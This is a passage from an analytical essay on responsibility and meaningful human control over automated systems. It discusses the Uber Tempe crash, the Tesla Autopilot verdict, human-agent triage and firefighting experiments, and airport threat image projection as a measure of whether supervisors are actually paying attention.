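The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their inattention; Herzberg's decision to cross where she did; and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

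Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, another county's prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

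Uber paid, as Air Canada did, but Vasquez, its employee, got the criminal record. Uber had made the decisions about braking, the second person in the car and whether to watch the recordings. It made them months before the crash, with time to think, and Vasquez had no say in them.

### The crumple zone and the gap

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the public discussion of both accidents focused on the operators' errors, although the control room at Three Mile Island had given misleading indications and the autopilot on Flight 447 had suddenly handed the pilots a confusing situation. EPIC, an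 organisation for ethnographers in industry, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

In Elish's account, this can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator is the most visible person when something goes wrong. Reassuring language also contributes. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* contrasts the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine with the more complicated way people and robots actually share control.

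The philosopher Andreas Matthias had the opposite worry. In a 2004 article, he argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can sufficiently predict and control it. If an ordinary machine misbehaves when operated as its manual directs, the operator can blame the manufacturer. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may come to behave in ways neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have foreseen. Blaming either would then be unfair, which leaves what Matthias called a responsibility gap.

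An organisation can try to close this gap by naming a person in advance, for example with a job description that makes the safety driver responsible for every collision. This settles whom to blame, but it doesn't give her any more control. If the gap existed because nobody could predict or control the machine, it still exists, and the safety driver takes the blame for it. The accountability strand carries this risk whenever people are held responsible because of their position rather than what they can do.

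The Tempe crash is a poor example of Matthias's gap, because it did not result from something the car had learned. People had decided that the car should discard Herzberg's past positions, make no allowance for jaywalkers and wait a second before braking. Uber's drivers routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to expect this. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash "was predictable and avoidable". Enough people could fairly have been asked to explain their actions, so there was no need to make someone responsible just to fill a gap.

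### A duty she could have met

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal, a clear view and an unambiguous instruction not to use a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her more slowly. Watching the road is an ordinary duty that most drivers manage most of the time, and the car's defects do not excuse Vasquez for streaming a television show instead.

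A defender of Vasquez can answer that supervising a car is different from driving one. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it among air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' crews. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", for which Uber had no effective countermeasure.

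This reduces her blame but probably doesn't remove it. Complacency explains her gaze wandering better than it explains a show that began before the car left the garage. But the 18 drivers whom Uber caught with phones suggest that the job made the violation likely. An employer that expects working conditions to lead employees to break a rule has a duty to do more than announce the rule.

Was it fair to hold her responsible? Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, write that philosophers usually set two requirements for moral responsibility: the person's action must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood enough about the situation. To meet these requirements in practice, someone supervising an agent needs authority, information, time and competence. The EU's AI Act makes some of these four conditions legal requirements.

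Vasquez had the authority to take control at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a button, but she had no authority over the software, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking or the number of people in the car. The condition therefore supports making her responsible for stopping the car, but not for how safe it was when she got in.

It is less clear whether she had enough information. The tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so she could not have learned from it that the system kept changing its classification of an object ahead. The only alert came a fifth of a second before impact. But she could have seen Herzberg without the tablet or the alert. The streetlights lit the crossing, and nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat. When police re-created the scene, an officer driving the same car at walking pace saw a pedestrian in dark clothes from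 637 feet away.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Braking from 44 miles an hour would have taken another 2.1 seconds. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, too late to prevent the crash, but she had lost the earlier seconds by looking away. The estimate may be somewhat generous to Uber, because an ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, whereas a supervisor first has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the car gave no warning that it would not act.

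Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and Uber had given her a performance award. She was competent to drive and to take over, but hardly anyone can watch a mostly reliable machine alone, night after night, without lapses, and training can only partly prevent them. Uber evidently came to agree, because when it resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

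By these conditions, it was fair to make Vasquez responsible for watching the road and braking when she saw someone, but Uber's design unfairly made her the main safeguard against every fault in an experimental car. Suppose she had left her phone at home and was logging an odd manoeuvre on the tablet when Herzberg stepped into the lane. Uber asked drivers to log events as soon as they safely could, so a prosecutor might have said that she chose the wrong moment. Herzberg would have died in the same way, and Vasquez would still have been the person nearest to the system, but blaming her would have been much harder to justify.

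### Dividing the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty, but an American civil jury can divide fault by percentages. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

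In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese repost of a story from the car news site Electrek.

The verdict avoids both outcomes that Elish and Matthias feared. The driver bears most of the fault because he took his eyes off the road, and Tesla bears a third because of what it built and how it sold it. Tesla still owes a very large sum because it alone must pay punitive damages.

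Tesla has appealed. On 9 November 2026 it was still urging the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

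According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. If so, McGee's case differs from Vasquez's on the condition of information. Vasquez had less excuse for trusting her system, because Uber had taught her its limits and told her to watch it constantly.

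The wider dispute is whether a maker must guard against careless users. A manufacturers' association says that the $243 million verdict against Tesla would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that such liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The manufacturers' objection is reasonable if such recklessness is unusual. But if drivers reliably stop paying attention once a car can mostly steer itself, the maker can predict their inattention and should design for it. This argument applies even more strongly to Uber, which employed its driver, chose her working conditions and had a camera pointed at her face.

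### A drone, six actions and a computer that removes some of them

An agent could help people who are inattentive or make bad choices by ruling out dangerous options. Faas and colleagues tested how this kind of support affects overseers' sense of responsibility.

They had 274 people each watch ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. The rest were greyed out because an AI system had supposedly judged them unsafe. The AI was simulated, and in the first nine videos it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible they, the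 AI and its developer were.

People who could select only one action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. The single-action group made better decisions than the others in the first nine rounds because the only action available was the right one. Reducing six actions to two did not improve decisions.

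This is a problem for anyone who wants human oversight to provide both safety and responsibility. Support improved decisions only in the group that was offered a single action, which left people effectively nothing to decide, and they no longer felt that the result was theirs. They could reject the action but rarely did, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and argue that it shouldn't count as oversight.

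The abstract says that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ. So it is unclear whether people who felt less responsible shifted some of the responsibility to the machine. The participants were also online volunteers with no drone experience, and nothing real was at stake.

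The study measured how responsible the overseers felt, and feelings are a poor guide here. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet people who could choose between two useless actions felt more responsible for it than people who had only one, apparently just because they had a choice. The study also doesn't show how outsiders would judge them. If a triage agent greyed out every placement but one, the doctor who clicked on it might feel blameless, but the patient's family might still blame the doctor, who would then be in a moral crumple zone too.

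### Control before the machine starts

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for control in the last few seconds. Wood (2026), writing about autonomous weapons, rejects the demand that a person be able to guide or override a system while it is operating. Requiring direct control over each attack would ban some defensive systems that intercept missiles, Wood argues, since these often have to work without a person's involvement. Wood still wants to require meaningful human control, but thinks people can meet that requirement in advance by limiting where, when and against what they use a system.

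Wood's example is a weapon that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night, when farmers and their heavy machinery are not in the fields. This is control even if nobody watches the weapon, because the commander has already ruled out most of the bad outcomes.

Wood also criticises Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. A thermostat that adapts to its owner's clothing may cool the office when the owner puts on a thick sweater, and so harm a visiting colleague who is ill. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood says it is still under the owner's control and the owner has been careless. A defender of tracking could reply that this sets too low a standard for control, because the word "meaningful"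 adds very little if a person controls a system no matter how it responds to the facts.

Uber had set limits of the kind Wood recommends. Its system worked only on mapped routes, at no more than 45 miles an hour, and Uber kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow. But Uber did not exclude busy roads at night, even though the software made no allowance for people who crossed away from a crosswalk. This was like using the anti-tank weapon beside a building site. After the crash, Uber confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour. On Wood's account, whoever chose the earlier limits would bear most of the responsibility for Herzberg's death.

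However, city streets are harder to control in advance than battlefields at night, because a company can't know who will step into the road. Limits tight enough to make a supervisor unnecessary might have made the tests useless. Wood also assumes that the people who deploy a system act in good faith and know its weaknesses, and rules out systems that keep learning during use. Matthias had such systems in mind, so even if Wood is right about weapons with fixed programs, the responsibility gap remains for machines that change after someone has set the limits.

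## The pandemic triage experiment: guideline adherence in four team designs

Wood argues that people can control a machine by limiting in advance what it may do. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried a related arrangement in their triage simulation. Participants stated which patient characteristics mattered to them, and an agent then placed every patient without their help. In the other three designs, the same participants placed patients alone, placed them with an agent's advice, or shared the patients with an agent.

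If people should be responsible for guidelines because they can judge context, teams in which a person does the judging should follow the guidelines better than an agent working alone. Participants who had an agent's advice or shared the patients with it did follow them better, but participants who worked alone had the lowest adherence of the four designs.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The researchers ran the experiment in February 2021, during the second wave of Covid-19. People in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon reach "code black", when they could no longer give new patients normal care. The government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. The protocol caused a heated public debate, which the researchers hoped would make the task feel serious. The hospitals never needed the protocol.

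Twenty-one people played the physician on duty. They were 19 to 47 years old and had a higher education, but none worked in medicine or studied it. Participants had to send each patient to intensive care (three beds), to the hospital ward (six beds), or home to a general practitioner. New patients kept arriving, and those who waited could get worse or die. Each session had 16 patients, but participants knew only that there would be between 12 and 20, so they could not be sure whether someone sicker was still to come.

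Each patient's card showed the severity of their symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status, profession, a short life story and a computer-generated face. Participants had a printed, simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines. They had to follow these guidelines as closely as possible but could decide for themselves where the guidelines gave too little help. According to the instructions, a physician under code black must look beyond the individual patient and do good for as many people as possible.

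Participants did the first session alone, then answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count when beds are scarce, and in which direction. A computer turned the answers into a personal agent. The three remaining sessions came in random order, and two of them used this agent. In one session, a different agent showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a placement, but the participant decided. In another, the participant and the personal agent divided the patients between them. In the third, the personal agent placed everyone, and the participant could only watch.

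### The ambulance nurse's standard

The expert whose judgement set the reference standard for adherence had worked as an ambulance nurse for more than 20 years. He read the guidelines and then went through all 64 patient cards. For each patient, he judged separately whether assigning them to intensive care, the ward or home would comply with the guidelines, and explained his answers. This took three hours, including breaks.

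The nurse didn't know how many beds were free. If he accepted only intensive care for a severely ill woman, and she arrived after the three intensive care beds had filled up, the participant would break the guidelines no matter where they sent her. There were nine beds for 16 patients, so at least seven had to go home unless a bed became free again, whatever the nurse thought they needed. Perfect adherence may therefore have been impossible, and nobody calculated the highest adherence participants could have reached.

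The researchers acknowledge that they should ideally have asked several experts. Asking a second nurse would have shown how often two experienced people agree about what the guidelines require. If the two nurses had disagreed about one card in five, for example, small differences between team designs would mean very little. Such disagreement is a greater concern than usual here because the guidelines were deliberately imprecise.

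### How the agent scored a patient

The personal agent gave each patient a score:

triage score = severity + (age + profession + fitness + gender + marital status) / 5

Severity was 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Each of the other five terms ranged from −1 to +1. Patients who scored 3 or more went to intensive care, those who scored at least 2 but less than 3 went to the ward, and those who scored less than 2 went home. If intensive care or the ward was full, the agent sent the patient to the next lower level of care.

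The values for age and profession came from the guidelines unless the participant's own preferences replaced them. Gender and marital status counted only if the participant wanted them to.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a 28-year-old single male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. The participant in their example prefers to give scarce care to older people, women, married people and care workers. The middle column below shows their calculation, and the last column applies the same rules for a participant with no preferences.

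| | Participant with these preferences | Participant with no preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | 0 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | 0 |
| Marital status | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the last five, divided by 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Triage score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Placement | Home | Ward |

The librarian lost a hospital bed because of the participant's preferences. The second example patient is a married 62-year-old nursing home nurse who is as ill and as unfit as the librarian. She scores 2.6 with the same participant and gets a ward bed. With a participant who had no preferences, she would score 2.0 if she had caught the virus at work, but only 1.8 if she had caught it elsewhere. In the second case, she would go home and the librarian would get the bed. Two participants could therefore get opposite decisions about the same two patients from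 agents that were supposedly applying the same guidelines.

The formula also uses the severity of a patient's illness to narrow the agent's choice to two places, and the other five terms decide between them. A severely ill patient can't score below 2, so the agent sends them to intensive care if the other terms add up to zero or more, and to the ward otherwise. In the same way, a moderately ill patient goes to the ward or home. The only exception is a patient with the highest possible value on all five terms. A preference about marital status can matter as much in this decision as the difference between average and very low fitness.

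### Adherence, survival and felt control

Over the four sessions, 54 percent of decisions followed the guidelines by the nurse's standard. If he had accepted exactly one placement per patient, random choices would have scored about 33 percent.

| Team design | Who placed the patients | Adherence | Fit with participant's own values (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Participant | Lowest | −0.02 |
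| Advice | Participant, after a recommendation | Second highest | 0.12 |
| Divided patients | Participant and agent | Highest | −0.22 |
| Autonomous agent | Agent, using preferences stated beforehand | Not significantly different from person alone | −0.14 |

The differences in adherence were statistically significant between every pair of designs except the person alone and the autonomous agent. This doesn't prove that those two followed the guidelines equally well, since 21 participants are too few to rule out a modest gap.

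More patients survived when the participant had advice or shared the work than in the other two designs. Survival also differed significantly between the advice and divided designs. The test results suggest that more patients survived with advice, although adherence was higher when the team divided the patients. These results are weak evidence about real hospitals because a simple model determined which patients survived. The researchers wrote the model to give participants plausible feedback and claim no medical validity for it.

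Participants did not report feeling more control in any one design than in the others, and they were about equally content with the decisions afterwards. Yet according to the article's abstract, participants who received advice or issued tasks to an agent "were able to exercise more control". They had more opportunities to intervene, and their teams adhered better to the guidelines, but their own ratings of control do not support the claim. A real difference in those ratings may have gone undetected, since a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in ten, and only 19 people gave complete answers.

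The questions were also poorly suited to measuring control over an agent. They asked whether participants had kept an overview, felt time pressure, made appropriate decisions and distributed care well. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that someone who had watched an agent distribute care well could answer the last question positively without having influenced any placement.

When the autonomous agent made all the decisions, participants liked the task less and found it less believable. They also reported a lower moral load, the researchers' term for how much effort and discomfort the moral side of the decisions involved.

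The scores for moral control averaged close to zero in every design. They compared each placement with the participant's stated preferences. If a participant favoured married people, for example, a married patient counted as +1 in intensive care, 0 on the ward and −1 if sent home. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect this was because their blunt questions didn't get participants to think deeply about their values.

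That can't be the whole explanation, because the autonomous agent's formula included the stated preferences, however shallow, and its placements still didn't match them. Perhaps few participants stated any preferences. The measure also doesn't account for how ill patients are. A married patient with mild symptoms should go home under almost any rule, but the measure counts sending them home as a failure to act on a preference for married people. With so few beds, there must have been many such cases.

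### Does it help to give a person the final word?

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams follow guidelines best when a person has the final word, either directly or by dividing the patients with the agent. They write that when the agent decided alone, the participant could not influence the decisions, which eventually led to lower adherence.

But the people who worked alone adhered least, even though they had the final word on every patient, so having the final word can't be enough by itself. At most, the results show that a person and an agent did better together than either did alone.

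Practice may explain part of this improvement. Participants had learned to use the screen before the first session, but they had not yet triaged any patients. By the time they worked with an agent, they had triaged 16 and had thought about which characteristics should matter. A final session without an agent would have shown how much they had learned. Since there wasn't one, it's possible that a practised person does as well alone as with an agent, and better than the agent alone. Practice doesn't explain the differences among the three designs with agents, because their order was random.

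Differences between the patients could also have affected all the comparisons. The researchers made four series of patients and used one for each team design, so every participant saw the same 16 patients when working alone and another 16 when receiving advice. They tried to make the series similar, but if one contained more patients for whom the nurse accepted only intensive care, the three beds would cover a smaller share of them, and adherence in that design would be lower whoever made the decisions. Rotating the series among the designs would have prevented this, as would a standard from the nurse that took into account what was possible with the remaining beds.

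The autonomous agent was also a poor test of how well an agent can follow guidelines, since it applied a mixture of the guidelines and one participant's preferences. When these differed, it might have violated the guidelines because it did what the participant wanted. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the agent's low adherence to the participant's lack of influence, but it could have resulted from too much influence. In their terms, such an agent gives the participant moral control at the expense of normative control. An agent that applied only the guidelines might have adhered to them better than the person working alone, or even the divided team. How much this mattered depends on how many participants stated preferences. If hardly any did, the agent was mostly applying the guidelines' own values, and participants' preferences explain less of its low adherence.

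The success of the divided team complicates this objection, because its agent used the same mixed score. The main difference was that this agent recognised two situations in which to involve the participant. If a patient's proper place was full, it pointed this out and let the participant take over the case. If several patients had scores within half a point of each other, it handed them to the participant. Otherwise, it handled its own patients alone.

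This is close to the division of labour that Hart's account of open texture suggests, in which an agent handles the cases a guideline clearly settles and a person handles the rest. The participant's judgement may have been most useful for the patients the agent handed over. But sharing also left the participant with fewer patients and more time for each, which could have improved adherence even if the agent had handed over patients at random. A fifth design with random handover would have separated the two explanations.

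So the experiment modestly supports the competence strand. When people worked with this agent, they contributed something it lacked, but they didn't show that they could apply the guidelines well without it. They had no medical training, and doctors who do triage regularly might have done much better alone.

### Keeping a bed for someone sicker

Some violations may have been deliberate. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a severely ill but fairly fit patient, whom the guidelines assign to intensive care. A participant who thinks the patient could survive on the ward, and expects worse cases to arrive, might choose the ward to save the intensive care bed. According to the researchers, participants discovered that following the guidelines strictly for each patient caused shortages later, so they looked ahead and achieved better adherence for the group as a whole.

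In their discussion of limitations, however, they write only that participants "may have" done this, and that the design can't show whether anyone did or whether it worked. The more cautious version is right, because a record that a severely ill patient went to the ward doesn't show whether the participant was saving a bed, misread the card or clicked in a hurry.

The strategy is also unlikely to have improved the adherence score. Suppose one intensive care bed is left. Anna, who is severely ill but fit, arrives first, and Bram, who is even sicker, arrives ten minutes later. The nurse accepts only intensive care for either of them. Whether the participant gives the bed to Anna or saves it for Bram, only one of the two placements complies, so the score is one out of two. If Bram never arrives, saving the bed reduces the score from one out of one to zero out of one.

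Saving the bed could still save a life, because Anna may survive on the ward and Bram may not. The researchers could count this as better adherence only if they measured against the purpose of the guidelines, which was to do good for as many people as possible. The nurse applied the guidelines to one patient at a time, so his standard could not account for the benefit of saving a bed. Participants had to follow the rules for each patient and also serve the interests of the whole group, and these instructions can conflict.

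A participant who saves a bed breaks a rule to achieve what its authors wanted, unlike a doctor who bends the protocol out of compassion. If the issuing authority would approve, the participant has good normative control despite a poor adherence score. But the authority might reasonably disapprove, since Anna might die while the bed is held for a patient who never comes.

Looking ahead is a plausible example of the judgement that people are supposed to contribute. The agents couldn't do it because their formula included waiting patients and free beds, but not patients who might come later. They also couldn't recognise that a participant's goals had changed. In the divided team, a participant could save the last intensive care bed for a future patient, and the agent could then give it to the next person with a score of 3.

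Researchers could investigate these deviations with a better design. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that experts could judge each decision in its context, including the beds left at that moment, though this would take much more work than judging each card once. They also suggest reconstructing a situation and interviewing participants as they make the decision again, to measure what they experienced. These interviews could also help explain the deviations. If a participant says "I was keeping the bed for someone worse", researchers can check whether that participant saved beds consistently. Asking during the original session would be more reliable, because people can invent good reasons afterwards, but it would interrupt the task.

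### When professionals watched the agent decide

The same research group had already tried the simulation with seven health professionals in November 2020 (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The participants thought aloud as they placed patients and then discussed each team design with an interviewer. On average, they rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

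The professionals felt in control when the agent only gave advice and they had the final word, and all of them felt strongly responsible for the patients. But many changed their decision when the agent disagreed with them. They assumed that its advice represented what other doctors would do, and one said, "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, who had chosen care for each patient as if there were no shortage of beds.

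When patients were divided between human and agent, most participants found it hard to keep an overview because the agent might fill a bed they wanted for one of their own patients. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients too, which took up some of the time they had gained, but they valued being able to take a patient back. Two participants relied on the agent instead, after noticing that it followed the preferences they had stated.

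When the agent decided everything, the professionals felt uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for its decisions. One said, "I do not feel part of a team". None felt that they controlled the agent through the preferences they had given it, though some recognised those preferences in its decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their control come late. Taking a patient back from the agent has an immediate effect, whereas an answer on a questionnaire has an effect only when the agent later uses it. But the two kinds of control also differ in whether people can overrule the agent. Professionals who took back a patient made a decision about a particular person and could change it, while those who had filled in the questionnaire could do nothing about an agent's decision they disliked. The professionals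 often complained about this, so it may have mattered more than the delay. An agent that let people set rules in advance and also veto individual placements would help to separate the two explanations.

The study was exploratory. All seven professionals went through the designs in the same order, with the autonomous agent last, so tiredness or familiarity may have affected their opinions. They also worked under such time pressure that they rarely read the agent's explanations, though they later said these were useful.

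Unlike the professionals' ratings of control, those of the 2021 participants did not differ between the designs, but part of this contrast may come from how the statements were grouped. Both studies used almost the same eight statements, which Van den Bosch and colleagues later split into two groups of four. They put "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients" under moral load rather than control. Moral load fell when the agent worked alone, so participants without medical training may also have felt less responsible, though the article reports only the combined score.

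This complicates the accountability strand. A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for an agent she instructed at the start of her shift, and the law may allow it. But if she feels its decisions have nothing to do with her, she is less likely to watch it or improve its instructions afterwards. Knowing that the researchers expected them to remain critical and held them responsible for the agent's behaviour made little difference to the professionals.

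### Taking decisions back from a firefighting agent

When patients are divided between a person and an agent, someone has to decide which cases go to the person. In the triage experiment, the agent made this decision when beds ran out or scores were close. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested how many decisions an agent should hand over and whether people take back those it wrongly keeps.

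Each of the 72 participants supervised two agents that searched burning offices for victims in a simulation based on the work of the Rotterdam fire brigade. Sometimes the team had to make a morally difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building. The agent calculated the decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on the ratings of 54 other people. It handed the decision to the participant if the score was above a threshold and otherwise kept it. Participants could overrule this allocation in either direction.

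For a decision to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula started at 6.47. It subtracted 0.05 for every minute before the building might collapse, 1.91 if the temperature was below the safety limit, and 0.48 if the victim was close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim far from the source, the result is 6.47 − (40 × 0.05) = 4.47. The less autonomous agent, with a threshold of 3.5, would hand this decision over, while the more autonomous agent, with a threshold of 5, would keep it.

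Survey answers had suggested that people become uncomfortable with an agent deciding once the score exceeds about 4.2. So when the more autonomous agent kept a decision with a score of 4.47, the researchers thought the participant should take it back. Participants did this in only 27 percent of such cases. (The threshold of 4.2 measures people's comfort and is not an independent moral standard, so some participants may have thought about a case and reasonably left it to the agent.)

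The less autonomous agent gave people 71 percent of the decisions, and the more autonomous one gave them 19 percent. Only about half of the participants noticed a difference between the agents, and those who did preferred the less autonomous agent by two to one. The share of victims rescued did not differ, and most participants rescued everyone.

Verhagen and colleagues also calculated an overall score for meaningful human control. They took the lowest of the scores for how much control people felt, how well they understood the situation and the agent, whether they intervened correctly, and how responsible they felt, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. The overall score averaged 51 out of 100 with the less autonomous agent and 47 with the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and some of it probably comes from how the researchers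 defined the score. The more autonomous agent kept many decisions that participants were supposed to take back, which gave them many more chances to lose points for not intervening.

Participants took back more decisions when the agent described the possible consequences of each option than when it showed how features of the situation had contributed to its score or gave no extra explanation. With the more autonomous agent, this effect grew stronger as decisions became more sensitive. A triage agent could similarly show that a patient might die at home, rather than only displaying a score of 1.2.

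The firefighting experiment can't confirm that handing over more decisions improves guideline adherence, because it didn't measure adherence. Both agents followed firefighting guidelines as far as they could. The experiment does bear on whether a person who can overrule an agent will do so. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a focus group in which two of five specialists said that needless interventions matter little for human control but missed ones matter a great deal. All five thought that missing an intervention because of overload indicates a lack of control.

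By that test, a hospital can't rely on a doctor's right to reclaim patients from an agent, because a busy doctor may not notice that the agent has kept a borderline patient. The agent should hand over such patients itself, with a warning of what might happen to them.

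## Planted threats in airport screening: why adherence is weak evidence of control

An airport screener checks X-ray images of passengers' bags to keep bombs off planes. A record of never letting a bomb through is almost no evidence that the screener does this well, because hardly anyone brings a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in ten million contains a bomb and a screener checks 25,000 bags a year. The screener would encounter a bomb about once in 400 years, so even one who never looked at the images would very likely retire without having let a bomb through.

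A doctor who supervises a good triage agent has the same kind of record. If the agent nearly always follows the protocol by itself, the hospital will see a month of correct placements whether or not the doctor is watching. This is why Van den Bosch and colleagues call adherence a weak measure of normative control. Airports have had longer to deal with this problem, and their solution is to plant fake weapons.

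### Threat image projection

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce software that would show screeners fictional images of items such as guns at random and record their responses. Officials also hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Many airports now use this method, called threat image projection.

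Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. It does this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener has to check the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

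The screener's score is the hit rate, the percentage of inserted items that the screener detects in time. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

A hit rate alone is misleading, because a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 percent. The airport also needs to know how often a screener raises a false alarm, and it can't measure this properly for cabin bags. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that the software makes the same entry whenever a screener presses the button for a bag in which it has planted nothing. A screener who finds a real gun therefore gets the same entry as one who mistakes a hairdryer for a gun. Among the 333 screeners in the study, the rate of such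 entries ranged from 0 to 19 percent, so some were evidently much readier to press the button than others. False alarms are easier to measure for checked luggage. Those screeners often don't see the passengers, so the software can show them stored images of entire bags, including harmless ones, and count how often they raise a false alarm.

Scores also depend on luck, since a knife lying flat in a half-empty bag is easier to see than one standing on edge behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes for the luck to even out. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have this reliability:

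new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, and twice as many would have given about 0.82. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person tested. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8, and most screeners hadn't seen that many. Average scores had risen, which left little room for the best screeners to differ from the rest. Screeners may have become better at the job or come to recognise the stored images.

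The airport also ran 1,184 tests in which people carried real banned items through its checkpoints, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. Screeners who did better on the inserted images were more likely to find the real items, so the software measures something relevant. But scores were higher on the inserted images than on the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90 percent of the images to detect 90 percent of real threats.

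### Do people miss things because they are rare?

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people gave up each search sooner after a long run of pictures with nothing to find.

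Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. The researchers asked 20 young adults to search for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

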